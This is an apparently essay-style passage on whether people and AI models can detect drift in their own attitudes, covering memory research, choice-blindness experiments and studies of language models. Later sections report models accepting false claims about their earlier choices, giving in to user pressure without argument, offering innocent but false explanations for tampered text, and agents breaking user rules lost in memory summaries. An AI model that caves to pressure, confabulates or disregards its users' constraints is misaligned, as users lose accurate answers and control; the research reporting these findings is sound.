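"Too low" means too low relative to the other characteristics. A rating of 5.4 out of 11 can't be converted into standard deviations, so the survey can't show that people underestimate personality change in absolute terms. They might have estimated personality change about correctly and overestimated change in everything else.

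The comparison also uses averages, which can hide a lot, as Ann and Ben show. The instructions asked about the population, but someone who rates life satisfaction as changeable may be thinking of the ups and downs in individual lives, which the MIDUS ratings confirm. A person can also believe that most people mellow with age without expecting to do so themselves. The study therefore supports the idea that people hold a general theory of stable personality, but it doesn't test anyone's forecast of their own future.

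Of the 32 characteristics in the panels, the importance people gave to religion was the closest to a value. Adding up all rises and falls, its average changed less over the lifespan than any other characteristic's. This fits the view that values are steadier than most things about a person. But many people may have become more religious while as many others lost their faith, and the average would hardly show it.

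Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked people about themselves, and the answers depended on the trait. Participants thought that their openness to experience and their social vitality, a part of extraversion, had increased but would not change in the future. This resembles the end-of-history illusion, but without a later measurement we can't tell whether the forecasts were wrong. The remembered increases may be less reliable than the forecasts, since average openness and extraversion were both lower at age 90 than at age 15 in the eight panels. However, some participants may have been at an age when these traits do rise.

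### Do people understate past change or report it correctly?

In most research on remembered attitudes, people understate how much they have changed. Yet Quoidbach and colleagues concluded in 2013 that people report about the right amount of past change and misjudge only future change. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a group can report the right total even when its members are wrong about how much they themselves have changed.

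Suppose that five people in a group of ten have changed by 2 points and the other five haven't changed. The first five report no change, and the other five report a change of 2 points. Every member is wrong, but the group's average is exactly right because the actual and reported changes both total 10 points.

The Pennsylvania voters came fairly close to this. On welfare reform, those whose opinions had changed were no more likely to report a change than those whose opinions hadn't. The voters understated how many of them had changed only because few people in either group reported a change. If they had all believed that opinions change easily, and about half of each group had reported a change, the total would have been roughly correct without anyone remembering better.

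A belief about change can therefore determine by itself how much change people report. In Gregory Markus's study, parents thought their political views had changed more over nine years than their children thought theirs had, although the two generations had changed by similar amounts. Lowenthal and Loewenstein attribute this to the common belief that people grow more conservative with age, which leads older people to remember being more progressive in their youth than they were.

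The 2013 check could not have detected such errors, because it compared the French participants' memories with changes in a different group of people.

Molouki and colleagues had each student's original answers, so they could compare remembered change with actual change both for the group and for individual students. When increases and decreases were allowed to offset each other, average remembered change across all measures differed from actual change by only 0.03 standard deviations. But the same students understated the size of their individual changes by 0.51 standard deviations, although some of that gap was noise. The averages matched partly by chance, because students in the first study remembered more improvement than they had made, while those in the second remembered the right amount or too little.

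Whether people understate or overstate change also depends on the subject. People usually assume that their political opinions are steady, at least over a few months, and understate how much they have changed. Many assume that their lives and characters have improved, and they can overstate that change. In MIDUS, the changes in satisfaction that people remembered were more positive and more varied than the changes in their recorded ratings. Their recollections missed their old ratings by about 1.9 points. They would have missed by about 1.5 if they had assumed that nothing had changed.

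Those memories still contained some information. Based on the published correlations, remembered and actual changes in satisfaction correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for predicted and actual changes. Both figures are probably too high, because both changes in each pair are calculated using the same rating from the second survey and so share its noise. People seem to know somewhat more about how they have changed than about how they will change.

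A woman who assumes she has changed about as much as most people her age may well be right about the amount. She could know that from these studies without remembering anything, but it would not tell her whether she now cares more or less about security.

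## How much drift a comparison from memory can reveal

Someone who compares her present values with the ones she remembers will miss small changes, and we can roughly estimate how large a change must be before she notices it. The calculation here is only an illustration. It does not come from any of the studies, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose that a woman perceives a fixed fraction of any change:

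perceived change = w × actual change

The weighting formula gives this result for someone who has an accurate memory trace and assumes she hasn't changed. Let w be 0.25, about the share of the change that students noticed in the spanking experiments before any correction for regression to the mean. Suppose she concludes she has changed only if she perceives a difference of at least 1 point.

She must then drift by 1 / 0.25 = 4 points before she notices. On the students' 9-point scale, that is the distance from the midpoint to either end, so she could go from having no opinion to complete conviction without noticing. With a w of 0.4, a more generous estimate for the same students, she would notice after drifting 2.5 points.

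### Half a point a year

Slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the woman's view moves by half a point a year for ten years, and each January she compares it from memory with her view a year earlier. Each comparison would show a change of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 points, which is far too small to notice. After ten years her view has moved by 5 points, though she found no change in any of the ten comparisons.

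A single comparison across the whole decade would work better. If she still has the original memory trace and gives it the same weight, she will perceive a change of 1.25 points and notice it. But a memory from ten years ago is probably weaker than one from last year. The yearly checks could also interfere with the original memory, if she remembers what she concluded last January instead of what she thought at the start. The table shows how much change she would perceive since the start in each case.

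| Years | Actual change | Perceived, if w stays at 0.25 | Perceived, if w shrinks by a tenth each year | Perceived, if each check replaces the old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

In the fourth column, perceived change peaks at just under half a point and then starts to fall, because her memory fades faster than the drift adds up. In the last column, it levels off at about a sixth of a point however long the drift continues. Assuming that she replaces the whole memory every year is extreme, but it shows that frequent checks can hide a drift if she keeps no record of them. If she had written down her view each January, her notes would show all 5 points.

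### When the memory has moved too

If a woman's memory of her past attitude has shifted all the way to her present view, the change she perceives no longer depends on how much she has actually changed. The same is true if the memory is gone. If she assumes that she hasn't changed, she will perceive no change, whether she has drifted by 1 point or by 8.

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) suggests how a memory could drift like this. An adult who returns to a childhood classroom often finds the desks much smaller than he remembers. Dennett supposes that people remember sizes as multiples of an internal standard that grows as they do, so the remembered desk grows too.

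The adult discovers his mistake because the desk is still there. People can't check an old value this way unless someone recorded it.

### How much to conclude from finding no change

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she has drifted. She searches her memory and finds no change. Suppose also that people who have drifted find no change 70% of the time, and people who haven't drifted find none 90% of the time. These rates are invented for the example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

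probability of drift = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 0.44

So finding no change should lower the probability that she has drifted only from 50% to about 44%. If she had found a change, the probability would have risen to 75%, because people who haven't drifted rarely find one. The invented rates also assume that memory detects drift better than it did in the 1972–76 party panel, where people reported no change almost equally often whether or not they had drifted.

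The value of her search also depends on how large a drift she is worried about. The earlier calculation now includes random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. She still reports a change whenever she perceives a difference of at least 1 point in either direction. The last column compares each size of drift with no drift, starting from even odds.

| Actual drift | Average perceived change | Chance that she finds no change | Probability of drift after finding none |
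|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | – |
| 1 | 0.25 | 88% | 49% |
| 2.7 | 0.68 | 70% | 44% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 34% | 27% |

Finding no change is decent evidence against a drift of 5 points, but it says almost nothing about a drift of 1 point.

### Why looking again adds little

Searching her memory again would probably add little, because she would be consulting the same memory with the same assumptions, and an error in the first search will probably recur. If the searches were independent, ten that found nothing would lower the probability of drift from 50% to about 7%. Suppose instead that nine times out of ten the second search repeats the first result, and otherwise it is a fresh attempt. Finding nothing twice would then lower the probability to 43%, compared with 44% after one search.

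Repeating the question can average out random slips, such as a moment's confusion about the scale, but it can't remove a bias toward the present that affects every answer. If the woman said 8 in 2003 and tends to recall a 4, asking her fifty times will produce a precise estimate of 4.

A second check is useful if its errors come from a different source than the first's. Dennett describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have worked for Maxwell House for about six years. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as it always did. Dennett suggests a blind test in which Chase tries to identify coffees he tasted only minutes before. If he fails, we have good reason to doubt his memory of a taste from six years ago. Similarly, the woman could try to recall some old opinions she wrote down, then look at her notes. If she gets those wrong, she should put less trust in her memory of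 the others.

### Noticing a change and judging it

Both tasters used to love the coffee and now dislike it. Chase thinks his standards have changed because he has become more sophisticated. Sanborn thinks his standards are the same but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, although he admits he can't detect any change from day to day. Dennett argues that they can be fairly sure they have stopped liking the coffee, but without outside tests their explanations are "sheer guessing". Even with outside tests, it would be hard to tell a small change in taste from a small change in standards.

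The same difficulty arises with values. A woman who no longer admires a politician may not know whether he has changed, whether she has learned more about him, or whether her values have drifted and she now cares about different things.

Even a perfect memory would not show whether the change was an improvement. Chase regards his new taste as better, but he judges it by the standards he has now. Someone who now puts security ahead of independence will tend to approve of that change for the same reason, though her younger self might have been appalled. Her approval is weak evidence that she has improved, since she would probably approve of many other changes too.

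People tend to describe their own changes favorably. Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White (2022), in *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self*, asked participants how their impressions of themselves and other people had changed on 133 traits. Participants reported that their views of themselves had become more positive and their views of others more negative.

Looking at the reasons for a change may help. The woman who turned against the Iraq war because she learned that the intelligence was bad can point to a reason her 2003 self would also have considered important. Such a reason is harder to find when her view of what is important has changed.

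### Objections to the calculation

Because the bias is only partial, people should still notice large changes. In the calculation, a drift of 5 points is more likely than not to be noticed if the original memory survives. Smaller changes are harder to notice, as are slow ones that continue after the person has forgotten their original attitude.

People also report conversions, and they sometimes exaggerate how much they have changed. Graham and Coppock cite a review by the psychologists Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty, who conclude that people can overestimate or underestimate the change. A religious conversion is easier to detect than a slow drift because it often comes with a date, a ceremony and friends who remember it.

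But a tendency to report change doesn't make people better at detecting it. Suppose only 40% of people who have drifted find no change, compared with 50% of people who haven't. Finding no change still lowers the probability of drift from 50% to 44%, while finding a change now raises it to just 55%.

People sometimes report changes of attitude that didn't happen. In one of Graham and Coppock's surveys, 70% of Republicans said that a list of the provisions in the 2017 tax cuts made them more supportive of the law. In another group, who could first say how much they supported the law, only 30% said the list made them more supportive, according to the figures reprinted in *Errata*. The groups were small, at 37 and 47 people, but the accompanying experiment found no clear effect of the list on either party.

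A more serious objection is that w comes from students' opinions about spanking, and people may remember values they have lived by much better. If w were 0.75, a drift of 1.3 points would be enough to notice.

On the other hand, people may remember their values in a form that is easy to revise. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of events a person has experienced, from semantic memory, which Andonovski and Michaelian (2025), in *Memory*, describe as a store of general knowledge. "I have always been independent" seems closer to general knowledge about oneself than to the memory of an event. A woman could revise it gradually without contradicting any event she remembers. We don't know which effect is larger, so 0.25 could be too low or too high for values.

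### Is reconstruction just what remembering is?

The calculation treats the influence of the present as an error. Some philosophers think that memory works by building a picture of the past from whatever information is available, and that this needn't make it unreliable.

The traditional alternative is the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher developed in 1966. On this theory, a person remembers an event only if her experience of it left a trace that helps produce her present memory. Without that connection, she is only imagining the event, even if she happens to get it right.

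Kourken Michaelian rejects this requirement in *Mental Time Travel*, a summary of his 2016 book. He argues that people create a new representation each time they remember, often using information from elsewhere, and that they use the same mental system to imagine the future. In his simulation theory, "to remember just is to imagine the past". A person remembers if the system works properly and she represents an actual past event. A trace may often play a part, but it isn't necessary.

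McCarroll (2020), in *Remembering the Personal Past*, objects that this theory makes forgetting hard to explain. If someone can remember an event by using photographs and other people's stories, she could in principle always remember it, even after every memory trace of it had gone. McCarroll also thinks the theory would count some absurd cases as memories, such as Salvador Dalí's claimed memory of being in the womb. Michaelian replies in *Radicalizing simulationism* that the theory can explain why people forget their early childhood, but concedes that it can't rule out memories of events from before a person's birth.

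Michaelian still thinks memory can be reliable. He argues in *Mental Time Travel* that the outside information people use is mostly accurate, and that they monitor where it comes from, for example by considering how detailed it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* likewise says that memory normally generates new content, but that this does not generally make it less accurate.

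This is a good defense of memory in general, but as with the best-guess formula, being right on average doesn't help much in detecting drift. If 90 of a man's 100 attitudes have stayed the same and he assumes all have, he will be right about 90 of them and miss all ten changes. Monitoring may not help him either, since nothing about his current opinion marks it as an unreliable source.

Rivadulla-Duró (2022), in *The Simulation Theory of Memory and the phenomenology of remembering*, examines the theory's claim that people can tell remembering from free imagination because remembering has a distinctive feel. Even if they can, the feel might only show that someone is trying to recall their past instead of daydreaming. It wouldn't show whether their present view has influenced what they recall.

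The dispute therefore matters less for detecting drift than it might seem. Suppose the woman has no trace left of her 2003 opinion of the war and works it out entirely from her present one. The causal theory implies that she isn't remembering, while the simulation theory may allow that she is, but on both theories her answer would have been the same whatever she had told the pollster. If a friend then shows her a letter in which she defended the invasion, she finds out that she changed her mind, though the two theories may differ on whether she now remembers her old opinion or has learned it again.

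## Experiments that secretly alter a person's or a model's earlier answer

An old letter can show someone that they have misremembered a past opinion, but only if the letter is genuine. To test whether people notice a false record, psychologists have secretly changed people's answers and shown them the altered versions minutes later. Many people accept the altered answer as their own and even explain why they gave it, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

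In the first experiment of this kind, people picked the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the swapped-in face had.

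A slight preference between two strangers' faces is easy to lose track of, so later experiments used opinions that people might care about more.

### Moral opinions on a clipboard

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half the participants rated general principles, such as the claim that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

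The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper printed with some of the statements onto the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The participant's ratings did not change, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and summed up each one aloud ("so you do agree that...") before asking them to explain it.

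Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting people who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. At least one of the two reversals went uncorrected for 69% of participants. Three raters read the explanations without knowing the participants' original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

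The principles in this study are closer to values than most attitudes memory researchers have studied, yet people were not detectably better at noticing when someone had reversed them. This is some reason to doubt that values are safe from this kind of error just because they are more general than opinions about a candidate.

### Politeness and weak opinions

Some participants may have noticed the change but kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the researcher. Hall and his colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling people that they had unlimited time and that nobody would judge their opinions. Ticking the wrong box is also a common mistake that is easy to admit. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked whether participants had suspected anything like it. Few said they had, although saying so would have given anyone embarrassed about arguing the wrong side an easy excuse.

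*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence that people don't accept altered answers just to be polite, because its participants in Argentina took the survey online, without an interviewer. They still left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected. However, the software moved each answer only just past the midpoint, to 40 or 60 out of 100, so some participants may have seen the change and thought it too small to fix.

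It is harder to rule out that people had weak opinions to begin with. In the park, people with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals when they had originally ticked 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the others.

Neither result is conclusive. Reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4, so changes to extreme ratings may be easier to notice simply because they are larger. As with the spanking survey, people can also choose an extreme number without caring much about the issue. Weak opinions probably explain part of the effect, but some people who chose a 9 very likely meant it.

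Participants also had good reason to trust the survey form, since people rarely have their answers changed by sleight of hand. Even those who noticed a problem usually decided that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. By contrast, the students in the Challenger study mostly trusted their memories over their own handwritten accounts. They remembered a vivid scene that conflicted with the page, while a person who has just ticked twelve boxes may remember almost nothing that would contradict the form.

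### Swedish and Argentine voters

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. The researchers asked 160 voters which of the two main coalitions they supported and how far they agreed with 12 policy statements that divided the coalitions. For 113 of these voters, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favored the other coalition and stuck it over the first. The other 47 kept their real answers.

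On average, the experimenter altered 6.8 answers per person. Voters had to explain about four of these, and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter and the voter then added up the answers to see which coalition they favored. For 92% of voters, the total pointed away from their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. When they marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimeter line, their mark had moved an average of 15.9 millimeters toward the false result. The corresponding shift in the control group was 1.7 millimeters.

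The researchers concluded that 48% of the voters were open to switching coalitions, compared with at most 10% in the polls. The 48% is generous because it includes the voters who were undecided at the start, about 18% of the total, most of whom were still undecided at the end. About 29% began with a clear preference and gave it up, including 10% who switched to the other coalition. This is still a large effect for an experiment that took a few minutes. But it is sensible for a voter to reconsider when she is shown that most of her policy views apparently match the other coalition's.

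Rieznik and his colleagues tried a similar procedure before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In their face-to-face experiment, 56 people missed 60% of the alterations they had to explain, but none of those who had named a candidate switched to the other one. In the online experiment, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore replicated the failure to notice alterations, but not the effect on voting intentions. Some participants said the questions didn't cover their real reasons for supporting a candidate, which may well have been true.

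People in the online experiment were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they chose not to correct them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. A simpler possibility is that a mark near the middle of the scale looks like the answer of someone who isn't sure.

The effect may also depend on how flattering the false answer is. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. The researchers presented the altered answers as a sign of open-mindedness, and they acknowledge that the result might have differed if they had called people "wishy-washy".

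### Does the new opinion last?

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people at Lund University rate 12 political statements on a tablet. They then showed participants four of their answers, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. All participants had to confirm what the answers meant, and half also had to explain their reasons. The researchers waited a week before telling participants about the altered answers.

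Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a few minutes later, their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was still present about a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had explained their reasons. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results. Participants with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but politically involved participants did not.

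Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation because the software chose at random which target statements to alter, and regression would affect the unaltered ones too. The effect of giving reasons is also credible because the researchers randomly assigned people to explain an answer or merely confirm it. Apparently people can persuade themselves with arguments they make up on the spot for a position they never held. Bem had proposed something similar about people who write essays against their own opinions.

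The change may not last for every kind of choice. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found a short-term shift in preferences for faces, but according to Strandberg and colleagues, it had disappeared a week later.

A false record can also reverse the direction of the change a person perceives. Suppose a woman rates a policy at 80 out of 100, the software changes this to 25, and a week later she rates it at 60. Her actual change is 60 − 80 = −20. If she believes she first answered 25, her perceived change is 60 − 25 = +35, and she wrongly thinks she likes the policy more than she did a week ago.

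### People who judge AI responses

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two responses, and the developer uses their choices to train the model to give responses people prefer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing this work would notice if someone swapped their choices.

Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of AI responses. On four of the 20, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. But their explanations suggest that many of them had not really taken on the false choice:

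| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Details of the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped-in response | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

Language models sorted the explanations, with manual checks, and only about a fifth clearly defended the wrong response. People in the second row may have remembered their choice and barely looked at the page, or noticed the swap and not bothered to complain.

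The participants may also have had little reason to care which option they chose. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the options in many pairs were probably hard to choose between.

The experiment suggests that people would be poor at catching an error in their own recorded choices. It doesn't show that those choices are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary work of this kind. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings. The bug went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

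### Telling a model that it preferred the other response

Wu tested whether replacing the human judges with language models avoids the problem. Fifteen models each judged 200 pairs of responses. After a model picked one response and explained why, the next message stated as fact that it had made the opposite choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had picked B. In a control condition, the message had the same wording but named the response the model had picked, which separates the effect of the false claim from any effect of asking again.

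Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models accepted it more often when their preference was "weak". But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, which is a poor measure of how strongly the model favored a response.

Wu then had the models answer with a letter and no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 51.7%, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. It fell in one, and six kept detecting nearly all the false claims.

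DeepSeek-R1 accepted those claims even though the letter it had originally chosen was still in the conversation. It may have checked what the user said against the explanation rather than the letter. Or, like a polite participant in the park, it may have gone along with the user because it had no stated reasons in the conversation to defend.

In a separate condition, the user correctly stated which response the model had picked but said the other was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu could compare fairly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This failure differs from accepting a false claim about the past, because the user has correctly told the model what it chose. In the notation of earlier sections, pressure changes C, the current answer, while a false claim about the past targets R, the recalled one. Changing one's mind about a close call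 can be reasonable, but it is not reasonable to do so nine times out of ten when the user has offered no argument.

Wu regards successful detection of an altered answer as text matching rather than self-monitoring. That distinction matters for claims about introspection but much less for finding out whether an answer has changed. A person who wants to know what she thought in 2003 is also better off checking a record, if she has one, than relying on memory.

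### Changing words while a model writes

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, changed the models' own words, whereas Wu left them intact and made false claims about them. A language model writes text in small pieces, using what it has already written to produce the next piece. Cetoli had 19 models answer simple factual questions and replaced every "the" they wrote with an odd word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before they continued.

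Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of the replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, although 12% to 48% still contained the right answer. Between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned the odd word, but fewer than one reply in a thousand mentioned that a word had been substituted.

Models that did remark on the problem usually gave an innocent but false explanation, such as a typo, a joke, or an error in the user's question. After answering that a week has seven days, one model found "rowboat" in its reply, called it a mistake and claimed it had meant to write something else. The participants in the park who blamed their own misreading were wrong in much the same way. Both explanations were sensible, because such errors are far more common than secret tampering.

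Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that a model assigned to a piece of text before writing it. Surprisal rose after the substitutions in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54, so the geometric mean probability of the text that followed fell by about 6% to 42%. Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registers the interference internally, even if its reply doesn't mention it. But text that follows a nonsense word is harder to predict no matter who wrote the word, so the rise doesn't show that a model can tell its own altered writing from someone else's bad writing.

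The test can also make it hard for a model to describe the problem, because the description will probably include the word "the" and be spoiled as well. The models were all small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the strongest models may respond differently.

### An answer labeled as one's own

Whether a model keeps an answer depends partly on who appears to have given that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, often with advice attributed to a fictional model. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

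Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the researchers said the first answer came from another model of similar size, the rates were nearly equal, at 31.3% when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

An earlier answer is some evidence about what is correct, so it is reasonable to give it weight. But an answer from a similar model should be about equally good evidence, and Gemma gave it no detectable weight, so the label saying whose answer it was seems to have had more effect than the information in the answer.

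The researchers also replaced Gemma's visible answer with a wrong one in a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. So it did not simply copy whatever the transcript attributed to it, but about a quarter of the time it kept an obviously wrong answer that it had never given. The invented advice may explain some of those cases, since it sometimes supported the wrong number.

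### A secret choice that nobody had made

The experiments described so far all begin with a real answer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied what happens without one. He showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". Later he asked which one they had chosen.

The answers were spread across the ten options. In another version, the text included the model's secret choice, number 8, and the model then gave about 99.9% of its probability to that option. The models could therefore reliably report a secret choice when the text contained one.

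The first kind of report can't be a memory. With its weights fixed, the model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed. That text was identical in every run of the game up to the word "DONE", so every run was in the same state at that point. If the model later reports a 3 in one run and a 7 in another, the two reports can't both reflect a choice it had already made. The difference arose when the software randomly picked an answer from the model's probabilities at the end.

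Removing the randomness wouldn't fix this, because the later question is new text that changes the model's state. A model that answered 7 every time might have leaned toward 7 all along, or it might have started to only after reading the question.

The same error can create the appearance of drift. When Shkolnikov asked repeatedly about a choice that didn't exist, the model's answers kept changing, but they stayed the same when the choice did exist. A model that gives five different answers when asked five times what it has always valued may therefore have no fixed value, rather than one that is drifting. Political scientists face a similar problem with nonattitudes, the survey answers of people who have no settled opinion.

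The argument doesn't carry over directly to people. A woman can think of a number, say only "done", and still have the number in mind, because a transcript of her words leaves out most of what happens in her brain. Her later report could be a real memory, though nobody else could check it unless she had written the number down. A model could also record a choice in private notes before it replies, as long as the notes stay in its context.

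### What people and models can check

The 9% of swaps that Wu's human participants reported is not comparable to the better models' nearly perfect detection, because the models could see their original answer next to the false claim about it, while the participants' page showed only the swapped-in response. Participants would surely have caught more of the swaps if they had been able to scroll back to their real choices.

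Models resemble the people in these experiments more closely when someone edits the transcript itself. A person still has whatever trace the original answer left in memory, but a model's weights don't change during a conversation, so they hold no trace of what it said earlier. If the altered text is all the model has, it can only check whether that text looks like something it would have written.

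How much this helps depends on how firm its view is. Suppose that someone reverses one in every hundred of a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The model would normally say "yes" to a certain question, but finds "no" in its transcript. If p is the chance that it would say "yes", Bayes' rule gives

probability of tampering = 0.01p / (0.01p + 0.99(1 − p))

| How often the model would say "yes" | Probability that someone altered the "no" |
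|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they fit the pattern in the experiments. Gemma always answered the question about even numbers correctly and usually rejected a planted answer to it, and people in the park were better at noticing reversals of their more extreme ratings. Close calls are almost impossible to check this way. Many conflicts between values are close calls, and a slow drift from security toward independence could consist largely of deciding such cases differently.

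The calculation also assumes that the model judges the planted answer impartially, but the own-answer bias suggests it may not. Seeing "no" labeled as its own could make the model more likely to say "no" now. The calculation would also miss changes to the model's values from further training, because the model would judge the old answer by its new standards. Whether models can report such changes is a separate question.

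A model that can reread an intact transcript has a better record of its past answers than almost any person does. But if the transcript is wrong, the model has less other evidence of what it said than a person would. The text can also change without anyone meaning to deceive the model, as when compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary. The original could be compared directly with the current version if a copy were kept where neither the model nor its users could edit it, just as the psychologists could peel back the slip of paper and show people their original answers.

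## What AI agents lose when their memory is summarized

An agent's record of its own work can go wrong without anyone tampering with it. Early in a long job, a user might tell a coding agent never to use a certain database. When the conversation no longer fits in the model's context, software replaces most of it with a summary. The summary covers what the agent has built and what remains to be done, but omits the rule about the database. The agent may then use the database because it can no longer read the rule.

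### What happens during compaction

Compaction starts at a length set in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. In Anthropic's earlier documentation, the default was 150,000 tokens and the minimum was 50,000. Anthropic says that in the current version, a developer's program can also request a summary while the agent keeps working.

Some tools let developers choose a different model from the agent's own to write the summary. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a setting for this and says the other model is usually cheaper and faster.

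The default prompt in Anthropic's earlier documentation instructed the model to include anything that would help it continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." It didn't mention rules the user had set. A careful summarizer would include them anyway, but the prompt emphasizes unfinished work. Developers can replace this prompt with their own.

After summarization, the agent's input consists of the summary, any recent turns the developer chose to keep, and whatever comes next.

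Some tools also reload instructions from files. After a compaction, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads the project's main instruction file and rereads up to five of the files it used, choosing those that changed most recently. But rules that apply only to certain folders enter the conversation when Claude opens a matching file, so compaction summarizes them. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that has to last into the main file. A rule in that file is still only text that the model reads, so to block an action for certain, Anthropic recommends a hook, a piece of code that runs before the action and can stop it.

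Users can't always check what the summary kept. OpenAI's system returns an encrypted item that isn't meant for people to read, so a user who wants to know whether it still contains a rule has to ask the agent or watch what it does.

### Twenty constraints and three summaries

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested how well a project's rules survive repeated compaction. They placed 20 constraints in an 88-turn conversation and stated each one once, in passing. Each differed from what a developer would normally assume. For example, the client had vetoed Redis, a popular tool for storing temporary data, and the program had to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three.

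The researchers had a model summarize the conversation, added more work, and summarized the result again. The averages over five runs were:

| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Correctly retained | Partly retained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

Zahn and Chana report that the model expressed no uncertainty about the missing constraints and kept working with the usual defaults. They don't say how often this happened, so the claim is less well supported than the 46% figure.

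The model behaved differently when the researchers asked it directly about missing information. In another test, they compressed 2,000 made-up facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters and asked about 20 of them. The model answered 8 correctly, said 12 times that it didn't have the information, and never invented an answer. (The 8 correct answers are hard to explain, since 3,000 characters have room for only about 54 of the facts written out in full.)

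A model asked directly about a drug can tell that something is missing from its memory. An agent choosing where to store temporary data has no sign of a gap, because Redis works perfectly well for the task.

Zahn and Chana propose a rival design, in which software stores each fact or rule as a separate database entry outside the conversation. In their tests it kept all 20 constraints, though they had an interest in showing that compaction performs badly. The design also has a weakness, since an entry helps only if something looks it up. If the summary doesn't mention the client's veto, the agent may not search for it.

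### Which instructions disappear

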